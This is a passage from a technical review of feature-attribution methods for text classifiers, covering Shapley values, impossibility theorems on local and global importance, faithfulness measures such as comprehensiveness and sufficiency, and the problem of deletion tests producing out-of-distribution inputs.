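They also prove that Shapley values can credit a "globally irrelevant" feature. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the phrase covers any feature that does not mark a border between regions, including "funny", which decides half of all outputs. A feature that the model never uses gets exactly zero when the features are independent and the calculation is exact, so under these conditions a non-zero score proves that the word matters in at least one combination of words that the calculation considered. It doesn't prove that the word matters in this review or in many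 others.

### Global importance as an average

It would be odd for a model to rely heavily on age when predicting loan repayment in general, yet not to rely on it for any individual borrower. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, use this example to motivate two requirements. Let $\nu(x,S)$ be the value of knowing the features in $S$ for a single input $x$, and let $\varphi$ turn those values into an importance score for each feature $i$. Global values and global scores should both be averages of local ones:

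$$\nu(\mathcal X,S)=\mathbb{E}_x[\nu(x,S)],\qquad \varphi(\nu(\mathcal X),i)=\mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(\nu(x),i)]$$

They then proved that these requirements conflict with a set of axioms for global importance. Under these axioms, a feature's importance is at least the gain from adding it to all the other features, removing other features never increases its importance, and its importance is the smallest value that meets those two conditions. Only the Marginal Contribution Importance (MCI) satisfies all three axioms. It is the largest gain a feature brings when added to any set of other features.

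The conflict arises because the maximum of an average is not the average of the maxima. Suppose that in one text word $a$ is worth 0 alone, word $b$ is worth 1 alone, and the two together are worth 2. In another text each is worth 1, alone or together. MCI gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1 and 2 in the first text and 1 and 1 in the second, for averages of 1 and 1.5. If one averages the values before applying MCI, the scores are 0.5 and 1. (The paper prints 1.25 where the average is 1.5, a slip that doesn't affect the proof.)

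This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out MCI as a score that works both locally and globally, but it doesn't rule out Shapley values. These are weighted sums, so the average of the local Shapley values is the Shapley value of the averaged value function. Ordinary SHAP scores have a different problem. They keep their sign, and over the whole collection the positive and negative scores of a word's presence and absence cancel exactly. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but breaks the link that Harel and colleagues ask for, because the absolute value, like the maximum, is not linear. One solution is to define value as the reduction in squared error from knowing the words in $S$. Each word's local scores then average to its Shapley share of the variance in the model's output.

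We can infer little about a word's effect in any one text from its average effect, even if the average is exact. But the average does limit how often a filter can be badly wrong. By Markov's inequality, if a word's average effect per occurrence is below $\theta$, its effect can reach $t$ in at most a share $\theta/t$ of its occurrences. With a threshold of 0.05, a word that the filter drops can move the output by 0.5 or more in at most 10% of its occurrences.

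That guarantee is useful for a single dropped word but weak when the filter drops many. With a prevalence-weighted threshold of 0.01, each dropped word can move the output by 0.5 in up to 2% of all texts. Fifty such words could each affect a different 2%, and the filter would then remove a major reason from every explanation. Whether rare reasons add up like this in a real classifier is an empirical question.

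Harel and colleagues also prove a theorem about requiring a word's importance in the data to match its importance in any model that predicts the data perfectly. Suppose "Monty" and "Python" always appear together, and either one determines the label. One model could use only "Monty" and another only "Python", and both would predict perfectly. "Python" is unimportant in the first model and "Monty" in the second, so the requirement gives both words zero importance in the data, although they determine the label. For the global ranking, a list of words that predict the label in a corpus is therefore no substitute for measuring how a particular model uses them.

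### One set of weights for many inputs

A reader who carries a word's score from one text to another treats the explanation as a formula that still holds when the input changes. In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on this for methods that remove features, including LIME and SHAP. They call an explanation "efficient" if it reproduces the model's output on the input it explains, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They call a method "consistent" if it gives the same explanatory function for every version of the input with some features removed.

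Their example is an AI system that recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 of those units to three test results. A doctor might infer that without the third result the system would recommend 2 units. Instead it recommends 3 and attributes 1.5 to each remaining result. Both sets of attributions add up to the recommended dose, but the first would mislead the doctor about the effect of removing the third result.

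The theorem is that no method restricted to simple explanations can be both efficient and consistent for every model. A consistent method uses one function $g$ for all versions of the input. If $g$ is also efficient on every version, then $g$ equals the model everywhere, so the model must be simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For any model that is not that simple, at least one of the two properties fails.

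For the horror review, the scores 0, 1/2 and 1/2 match the model on four of the eight versions and are off by 1/2 on the other four. These errors arise because the explanation is restricted to one number per word. Adding scores for pairs of words removes them, because the model equals $x_3+x_1x_2-x_1x_3$.

The theorem concerns different maskings of one input, but the argument also applies to a collection of reviews. If a single table of word weights reproduced every output, the model would be additive, and deleting a word would have the same effect wherever it appeared. Local effects would then agree with per-occurrence influence, and the only harm from a global filter would be that it hides weak words. The further a model departs from additivity, the less its behavior on one review indicates about its behavior on another.

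Zhang and colleagues also consider splitting the versions of an input into groups, each with its own simple explanation. They show that the explanations' total error plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation. So unless a simple function already fits well, explanations tailored to be more accurate must also disagree with each other.

Their proposed remedy, Harmonica, gives up exactness on the original input and fits one polynomial to all masked versions of that input, including terms for pairs or triples of features. On IMDb film reviews, where they masked whole sentences, they measured how far each method's coefficients were from the correct ones for terms of up to three sentences. Harmonica scored 0.540 with pairs and 0.174 with triples, against 1.390 for SHAP and 5.343 for LIME (lower is better). The comparison favours Harmonica because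 it is designed to fit the terms being scored, most of which LIME and SHAP cannot express.

Even the sign of a feature's score may not hold across the feature's whole range. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call a method globally qualitatively faithful if a positive score means that increasing the feature always increases the output. They show that no method can achieve this for a classifier whose output rises with a feature over part of its range and falls over another part. Their example is an anomaly detector whose output rises as a measurement moves away from zero in either direction. At −0.5 the output is about 0.56. Increasing the measurement to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but increasing it to 1 raises the output to about 0.73, so neither a positive nor a negative score is correct. If the classifier is differentiable and never reverses direction for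 any feature, the sign of the gradient is correct everywhere.

Those proofs are for continuous inputs, but the condition for words is much the same. A word's effect has the same sign in every text only if deleting the word never pushes the output in the opposite direction. A word like "but", whose SHAP score was negative in one IMDb review and positive in another, may well fail this condition.

Potyka and colleagues also report that SHAP scores barely correlated with the weights of logistic regression models on three numerical datasets (0.17, −0.07 and 0.27), while LIME's correlation was at least 0.976. This is a weaker objection to SHAP on text. For a linear function, a Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so it has the opposite sign to the weight when the value is below average, which can't happen for a word that is present.

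### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer a model's behaviour near an input from the scores alone. Its theorems apply to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is a form of local accuracy in which the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

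Suppose the user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as a feature increases. Let sensitivity and specificity be the user's success rates for the two behaviours in the worst case. For any rule based only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss also gets success rates that add up to 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

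The proof starts with a model that depends on only one feature, so linearity and completeness fix that feature's score at $f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(X)]$. Changing the function away from $x$ can move the average to any desired value without affecting the function near $x$. A function that rises near $x$ and one that falls there can therefore have identical scores. The proof assumes that the baseline distribution $\mu$ puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the family of models is flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

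Because the theorems concern the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested simple functions and trained networks. The functions had the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score at $x=1$ disagrees with the function's slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at identifying whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

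These results don't transfer directly to words. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and the researchers expect it to extend to discrete inputs only if they can take more than a few values. A word has only two values, present or absent. In a model with one word, these are the only possible inputs, so the function can't be changed elsewhere and the score does reveal the effect of deleting the word.

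With several words, interactions between them cause the same problem. For the review with all three words, the horror model and the additive model $h=\tfrac34x_2+\tfrac14x_3$ both output 1, and the words have Shapley values of 0, 3/8 and 1/8 under both models. Yet deleting "funny" lowers the output of $h$ by 1/4 and leaves the horror model's output unchanged. A user who sees only the scores can't tell which model produced them, and so can't tell whether deleting "funny" from this review would change the output.

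Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They prove that the gradient reliably separates sensitive from insensitive features for tiny changes to a continuous input. Words can't change by tiny amounts, but testing whether deleting a word changes a particular output takes only one extra query. This test doesn't require a Shapley value or a global filter.

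### Keeping other regions out of the explanation

VARSHAP and R-LOCO both try to stop distant cases from distorting a local explanation, but they go about it differently.

*VARSHAP* demonstrates the error with three invented groups of patients, A, B and C. In one dataset, the outcome in every group is $X_1+0.2X_2$. In the other, the outcome in group C is $X_1-0.05X_1X_2$, and groups A and B are unchanged. The model behaves identically in both datasets for a patient at the centre of group A, yet SHAP's score for $X_2$ changes from positive to negative. The sign also changed when the experiment used the exact formulas instead of trained networks, so training error was not the cause. LIME's scores were much more stable.

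*VARSHAP* stays local by adding random noise around the input. It scores a feature by how much the output's variance changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged as in a Shapley value. It uses variance because squared deviation is provably the only continuous measure of spread, up to a constant factor, that is zero when the output never moves, treats increases and decreases alike, and adds up over independent sources of variation.

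VARSHAP treats increases and decreases alike, which is a real drawback for sentiment analysis. In a linear model with weight $w_i$, its score is $-w_i^2$ times the variance of the noise, so "awful" and "wonderful" would both get negative scores. The noise is also Gaussian, which suits a blood-pressure reading but not the presence of a word. The closest equivalent for text would be to delete only a few words at a time. The experiments cover handwritten digits and numerical tables. VARSHAP had the best average rank over nine measures of quality (3.39, against 3.74 for SHAP with sampled data), but SHAP ranked slightly higher on all three main tests of faithfulness.

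R-LOCO, from Amoukou and Brunel, averages importance only over cases with similar patterns of losses. In the horror model, grouping reviews by the words their predictions depend on separates those with "horror" from those without. For a review in the first group, R-LOCO then gives values that the filter could not: 1/8 for "horror", 1/4 for "scary" and 0 for "funny", measured as an increase in squared error.

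Their theorem guarantees such a result only if the group lies entirely inside one true region. If the group includes cases from other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share. In tests on an artificial switching function much like this one, R-LOCO's top features were the active ones 97% of the time, compared with 41% for Shapley values, 53% for LIME and 50% for an ordinary global ranking. On a function with interactions between pairs of features, R-LOCO fell to 67%. These comparisons left out the switch variables.

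Amoukou and Brunel also give a case where grouping fails. In $X_2\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(X_1)$, the sign of $X_1$ reverses the effect of $X_2$. Removing either feature increases the loss by the same amount in both regions, so the method can't separate them. They suggest grouping on signed differences as well. The pattern is common in language, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good", so a text version of R-LOCO would need that correction from the start.

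### Measuring how far an explanation carries

If exact agreement across texts is impossible, one can still ask how often an explanation carries over. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two probabilities for this, both over the texts that the model will meet in use. If $e(x)$ is the explanation of text $x$, then

$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

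$$m^s(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

They call $m^c$ consistency and $m^s$ sufficiency. Consistency has yet another meaning here, which is that texts with the same explanation should get the same prediction. If the explanation of a review is the highlighted word "great", consistency concerns other reviews where the method also highlights "great", while sufficiency concerns every review that contains the word.

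SHAP is perfectly consistent by this definition. Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two texts with identical scores must have identical outputs. LIME lacks this guarantee. SHAP's guarantee holds even when its scores assign importance to an inactive word, so perfect consistency is a weak reason to choose a method.

Sufficiency is closer to what a reader of highlighted words wants to know, but it doesn't show which words the model used. In the horror example, highlighting "scary" alone has a sufficiency of 3/4. Highlighting "scary" and "funny" raises it to 1, because every review with both words gets the output 1. Highlighting "horror" and "scary", the words the model used, also gives 1. A highlight can therefore have a sufficiency of 1 and still include a word whose deletion wouldn't change the output for this review.

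To estimate either measure, one collects $n$ texts and checks how often those that share an explanation also share a prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean-squared error of the estimate by

$$\frac4n+\Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of texts that receive explanation $\pi$ and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it counts as applying. The second term comes from explanations too rare to appear twice in the sample. For the consistency of a method with 1,000 equally common explanations, 10,000 texts bring the bound down to about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02. With 1,000 texts the bound is about 0.14, which is almost useless.

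The researchers prove that when every explanation is different, two methods can look the same on every finite sample even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. Lists of decimal scores for every word in a review are almost always unique, so one has to simplify them before testing. Rounding to one decimal place raised the estimated consistency of SHAP from 0.02 to 0.95 on a census dataset but left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

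Their experiment with text used short film reviews and a linear model over words:

| What the explanation highlights | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row are measurement failures, since the true values are 1. The top row is informative about the filter. Its highlighted word has the largest weight in a fully known additive model, so it is globally influential by any per-occurrence standard. Even so, the word alone is not enough to predict the label, because other words also count. The estimated chance that another review containing it gets the same label is only about 71%.

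Both measures depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. An estimate from film reviews would therefore need to be repeated on product reviews before anyone relied on it there.

### Finding the globally relevant features

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, from November 2026, uses nearly the same probability as sufficiency but looks for one set of features $K$ that applies to every input. The global relevance of $K$ is the probability that two random inputs get the same label if they agree on every feature in $K$. Sets with the same global relevance can differ greatly as explanations of a single input. In the horror model, all three pairs of words have a global relevance of 3/4. But for the review containing all three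 words, fixing "horror" and "funny" predicts the label only half the time, while fixing either of the other pairs predicts it with certainty.

With labels of −1 and +1 and independent features, the paper proves that

$$\text{relevance}(K)=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\bigr),\qquad f_K(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_K=x_K\bigr]$$

Here $f_K(x)$ is the average label among inputs that match $x$ on $K$. If it is near −1 or +1, most of those inputs have the same label, and if it is near 0, the labels are split about evenly.

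Finding the best small set of features for a single input is NP-hard, even when the model is a decision tree. Surprisingly, finding a nearly optimal global set is feasible. For a fixed set size, accuracy and number of values per feature, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. The global problem is easier because the squared coefficients that describe the model's behaviour add up to 1, so only a limited number of features can have a large share of that total, and the algorithm needs to search only among those.

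The paper also shows how choosing features one at a time can fail. In its "Synergy Trap", the label is always positive when a distractor feature is present. Otherwise, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain other features are present. A greedy method picks the distractor first, after which adding any other single feature doesn't help. In 28 of the 30 runs with at least three features to choose, it stopped with an error of 1/4, while the new algorithm found the perfect set every time.

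A global filter also ranks words one at a time, but it misses the odd-or-even features only if it ranks words by how well each predicts the label alone. A ranking based on deletion would detect them, because deleting any one of them flips the label whenever the distractor is absent.

On nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, the trap hardly mattered. The new algorithm found the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. The greedy method also finished in a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets reported in detail. With about 60 features, the new algorithm took hours and its guarantee was meaningless. A vocabulary has thousands of words, and they are far from independent, so for text the result only shows what is possible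 in principle.

### From proofs to measurements

The filter can't be proved reliable for all models, because the horror model is a counterexample. Whether a word passes or fails the filter also doesn't prove whether it matters in the review at hand. Even exact Shapley values don't determine the effect of a deletion, since two models can have the same values and different effects, so better sampling can't solve this problem.

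The proofs do not show how often trained text classifiers behave like the horror model. In an additive model a word's effect is the same in every text, while in the horror model "funny" has its full effect in some texts and none in others. Real classifiers lie somewhere between, depending on how much the effect of deleting a word varies from one text to the next. If it varies little for most highlighted words, a global filter could remove more spurious highlights than correct ones. If it varies a lot, the filter will often hide a word that drove the prediction or keep one that had no effect. Measuring this variation requires deleting words from real texts, and a classifier's response to a text with missing words does not always reliably indicate how it processes the complete text.

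## Deletion tests and their limits

A deletion test grades an explanation by removing either the words it highlights or all the other words, then recording how the model's output changes. These tests remain popular because they need little compute and no human judgement, and work with any method that ranks words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, June 2026) used two of them to grade LIME and SHAP on five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

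### Four measures

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of highlighted words. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without those words and $x_R$ for the text reduced to them. The two most common measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)$$

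An explanation is better when its comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and its sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone sustain the prediction.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives it a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone get 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, which is very good. Suppose the remainder, "a witty movie", gets 0.70. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.08. The highlighted words are enough for the prediction, but the model doesn't need them, because "witty" supports the same label. Many reviews repeat their verdict in this way.

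The area over the perturbation curve takes the order of the scores into account. The analyst removes words one at a time, starting with the highest score, and averages the loss of confidence:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R_k})\bigr]$$

Here $R_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scored words and $R_0$ is empty. Suppose removing "gorgeous", "seductive" and "witty" one after another lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.52. The losses for $R_0$ through $R_3$ are 0, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.26, which average 0.0925. Researchers first used this measure on images. For text, Tropeano and colleagues average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, so neither result depends on a single arbitrary choice of how many tokens to highlight.

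Infidelity, from the 2019 paper *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, also uses the size of the scores. Let $\phi$ be the list of word scores and $I$ a random change to the input:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For words, $I$ has a one for each deleted word and a zero for the rest, so $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. Low infidelity means that these sums are close to the actual changes in output. In the earlier "not bad" example, the Shapley values were 0.35 and 0.05, but deleting "not" lowers the output by 0.8 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.5. Each score is 0.45 below the actual change, so if the test deletes one word at a time, infidelity is $0.45^2$, or about 0.20. If it always deletes both words, infidelity is zero, because the scores add up to the total change of 0.4. Scores of 0.8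 and 0.5 would have zero infidelity on the one-word test but 0.81 on the two-word test.

### Why the measures rank explanations differently

In November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is an example with four features, which here can stand for four words. The full text scores 20, and deleting the words one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three competing explanations highlights its two highest-scored words:

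| Scores for words 1 to 4 | Highlighted words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top row gives the exact effect of deleting each word, so its infidelity is zero. The middle row has the best sufficiency because words 2 and 3 score 7 out of 20 on their own, while words 1 and 2 score only 1. The bottom row has the best comprehensiveness because removing words 3 and 4 leaves words 1 and 2, which score 1. The model is ordinary in that adding a word never lowers its score, and dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities.

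The measures conflict in this example even though every number in the table is exact, so better measurement won't always make them agree. One constructed example can't show how often they conflict in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to an ambiguity in what highlighted words mean. They could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. The paper shows that eight existing measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses they count as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results. It recommends deciding what the explanation will be used to assert, choosing a measure that tests that assertion, and publishing the choice with the reasons for it.

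American lenders must give a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to short history and high credit use, so a notice listing the top two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

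Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would fix that notice, but it fails when a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve which measure to use, even in their own case study. Their advice is sensible, but it will often narrow the options without settling on one.

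### Texts unlike the training data

The main criticism of deletion tests applies even with a suitable measure. Deleting words can leave a fragment such as "gorgeous seductive", which reviewers don't write as a complete review. A classifier trained on whole sentences has had little chance to learn how to treat such fragments, so its output may change because the text is broken rather than because of what the missing words meant.

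In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued for a more precise version of this criticism. They grant that, for any particular trained model, removing the words caused the output to change, but they question what that change is evidence of. They imagine a BERT model trained to label the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with BERT's mask symbol turns every input into a lone mask, which never occurred in training. The model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, and so does every explanation that uses this output for comparison. Readers will misread a word's score because they expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

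To find out how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues used two Transformer models, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base. They trained ten copies of each on two tasks, judging the sentiment of short film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- deleting the tokens and closing the gaps
- replacing them with the mask symbol
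- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- preventing the model's attention layers from using them
- averaging the output over words that a language model considers likely in the gaps.

Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. On film reviews, replacing the tokens with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask symbol. Deleting tokens, as LIME for text usually does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them. Filling the gaps with likely words produces the most natural text, but it regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

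These methods also define "absent" differently. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature with a fixed reference value, drawing its value from other inputs, and drawing a value that is likely given the remaining features. The last two are equivalent only when features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. In "a gorgeous, ___, seductive movie", the most likely words for the gap are other words of praise, which would restore much of the evidence the test was meant to remove. Words from unrelated reviews avoid this problem but may add new evidence.

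As a remedy, Hase and colleagues proposed including texts with missing words in the training data. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on complete texts but rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. The differences between removal methods almost vanished.

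They also compared methods for finding explanations that do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model per text. Their simplest method, random search, tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. In the main results, which cover BERT on five of the datasets with and without the extra training, random search always beat Anchors and Integrated Gradients. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a scale of 100. Only their Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets and makes small changes, keeping those that improve the result. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 with the ordinary model, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

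This result counts less against LIME than it seems to, because the search methods directly optimise the quantity used to grade them and LIME does not. The effect of the extra training is a more serious problem for the tests. Random search's sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 on the sentence-pair task, and its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on the yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that fragments that push the model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model is unfamiliar with such fragments. A good score on an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect how erratically that model handles fragments.

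The same doubt applies to the pruning experiments by Tropeano and colleagues. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each language model and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency often shifted even when accuracy stayed stable. The raw scores can't show whether the explanations became less faithful or the pruned models simply react differently to partial prompts.

### Comparing highlights with random words

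Removing almost any words lowers a model's confidence, so a large drop means little unless it exceeds the drop for words picked at random. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty built this comparison into a test of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deletes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

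$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(x_R)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. It then does the same for 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

For the film phrase, the empty text scores 0.50, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If that is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. But the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10, which is weak evidence from a single text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore used 500 texts per dataset.

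They ran each test twice, once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. A block list screened out replacements that would reveal the label, although it blocked nothing for the news-topic dataset. With replacement, the film phrase becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%.

Deleting 80% of a long review leaves a fragment quite unlike a review, while replacing those words preserves the length but adds unrelated content. On long IMDB reviews, the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention scores (which measure how strongly the network draws on each token) rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, perhaps because unrelated words can easily change how two sentences relate. Qwen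 2.5's win rate on e-SNLI was about 77% with either method.

The 44-point gap on e-SNLI is exceptional. For shorter texts the median gap was 1.7 points, and switching methods moved only 5 of 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both versions, which takes little extra effort, and agreement between the two is more convincing than a high score on one.

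With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had win rates below 50%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful". Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores and four used attention. The label is too strong for many of them, since six were between 47% and 50%, which is close to chance, and only two were below 40%. The lowest, 29.5%, was for GPT-2 on e-SNLI. In a separate experiment with the same standard task, GPT-2 got 31% of the answers right, no better than guessing among three labels, so there may have been little reasoning to explain. Other failures are clear. For the film phrase, for example, Llama 3.1's gradient scores selected "a" and none of the adjectives, and this choice beat none of the random sets with either method.

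A low win rate also doesn't show that the highlighted words are unnecessary for the prediction, because the test only measures whether they are enough on their own. In "not bad", keeping only "not" gives a retention of (0.4 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or −0.25, but deleting "not" flips the prediction.

The results for the larger models don't cover LIME or SHAP. LIME appears only in a smaller experiment with BERT, where its highlights significantly beat random words in 11.4% of short film reviews and in none of the IMDB reviews. Each p-value came from 100 random sets of words, so it could not be lower than 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covered all 500 reviews, as the paper's description suggests, it could count either no reviews as significant or at least 50. In that case, LIME's highlights could have beaten every random set in up to 49 IMDB reviews and the result would still have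 been zero.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations with high win rates resembled the words that people had highlighted as reasons for the correct label. On e-SNLI, the correlation between win rate and overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. The samples of 351 to 493 texts were probably too small to detect a correlation much below 0.14, and all came from one dataset. Still, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. To check the deletion measures themselves, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, which creates a known right answer that human highlights and random words do not provide.

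### Models trained for missing words

If the trouble is that models have never learned to handle missing words, one reply is to teach them. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned this idea into two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input before anyone makes the change. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for output $y$, and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation implies, then

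$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. The second condition, validity, requires that training included the kind of altered input used in the test. Deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input fails on validity, however accurate the scores may be.

Madsen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to predict the original tokens after a random share had been replaced with a mask symbol. Masked texts are therefore normal inputs for it. When they later trained it to follow instructions, they kept masking the user's text as well as the model's answers so that this would remain true. They score words using Integrated Gradients, with the mask symbol as the neutral baseline.

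This largely answers the criticism about validity, but it doesn't show that the word scores match the effect of masking. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in output when a mask replaces it, which would predict the effect of masking perfectly. But they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, which need not give the same number. That method also runs the model on blends of the mask's embedding and the word's embedding, while training used only the unblended ones. They report four measures of interpretability, most of which improved as they trained larger models and all of which improved in their scaling experiments. These measures concern a separate part of the model that represents labelled concepts, so they are not evidence about the word scores.

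Masking also changes what the test measures. A model that has learned to restore hidden words will predict from "gorgeous" and "seductive" that the missing adjective is probably favourable. It treats the masked word as unknown rather than as one the reviewer never wrote. The drop in output therefore measures what the word adds to the rest of the text, which is reasonable as long as readers know that the score means this.

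The approach has drawbacks, although the results don't isolate the effect of masking. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Afterwards it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 27.9% for Llama 2 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. Too much masking was harmful. The plan was to raise the share of masked tokens to 80%, but scores on two benchmarks began to fall when it reached about 50%. The score on one of them, the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak.

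Basu and Chakraborty object to fine-tuning a model just to test it, because people want to know about the model in use. This objection is right if the retrained copy exists only for evaluation, but it doesn't apply if people also use the retrained model, as Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues intend. Most users of LIME and SHAP, however, are explaining a classifier that someone else has already trained. For them, a more practical safeguard is to compare the highlighted words with random words under two removal methods.

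Training a model on masked text would also help with global explanations, since both measures of global influence rely on deleting words. An analyst could then mask the words instead and trust the resulting ranking more.

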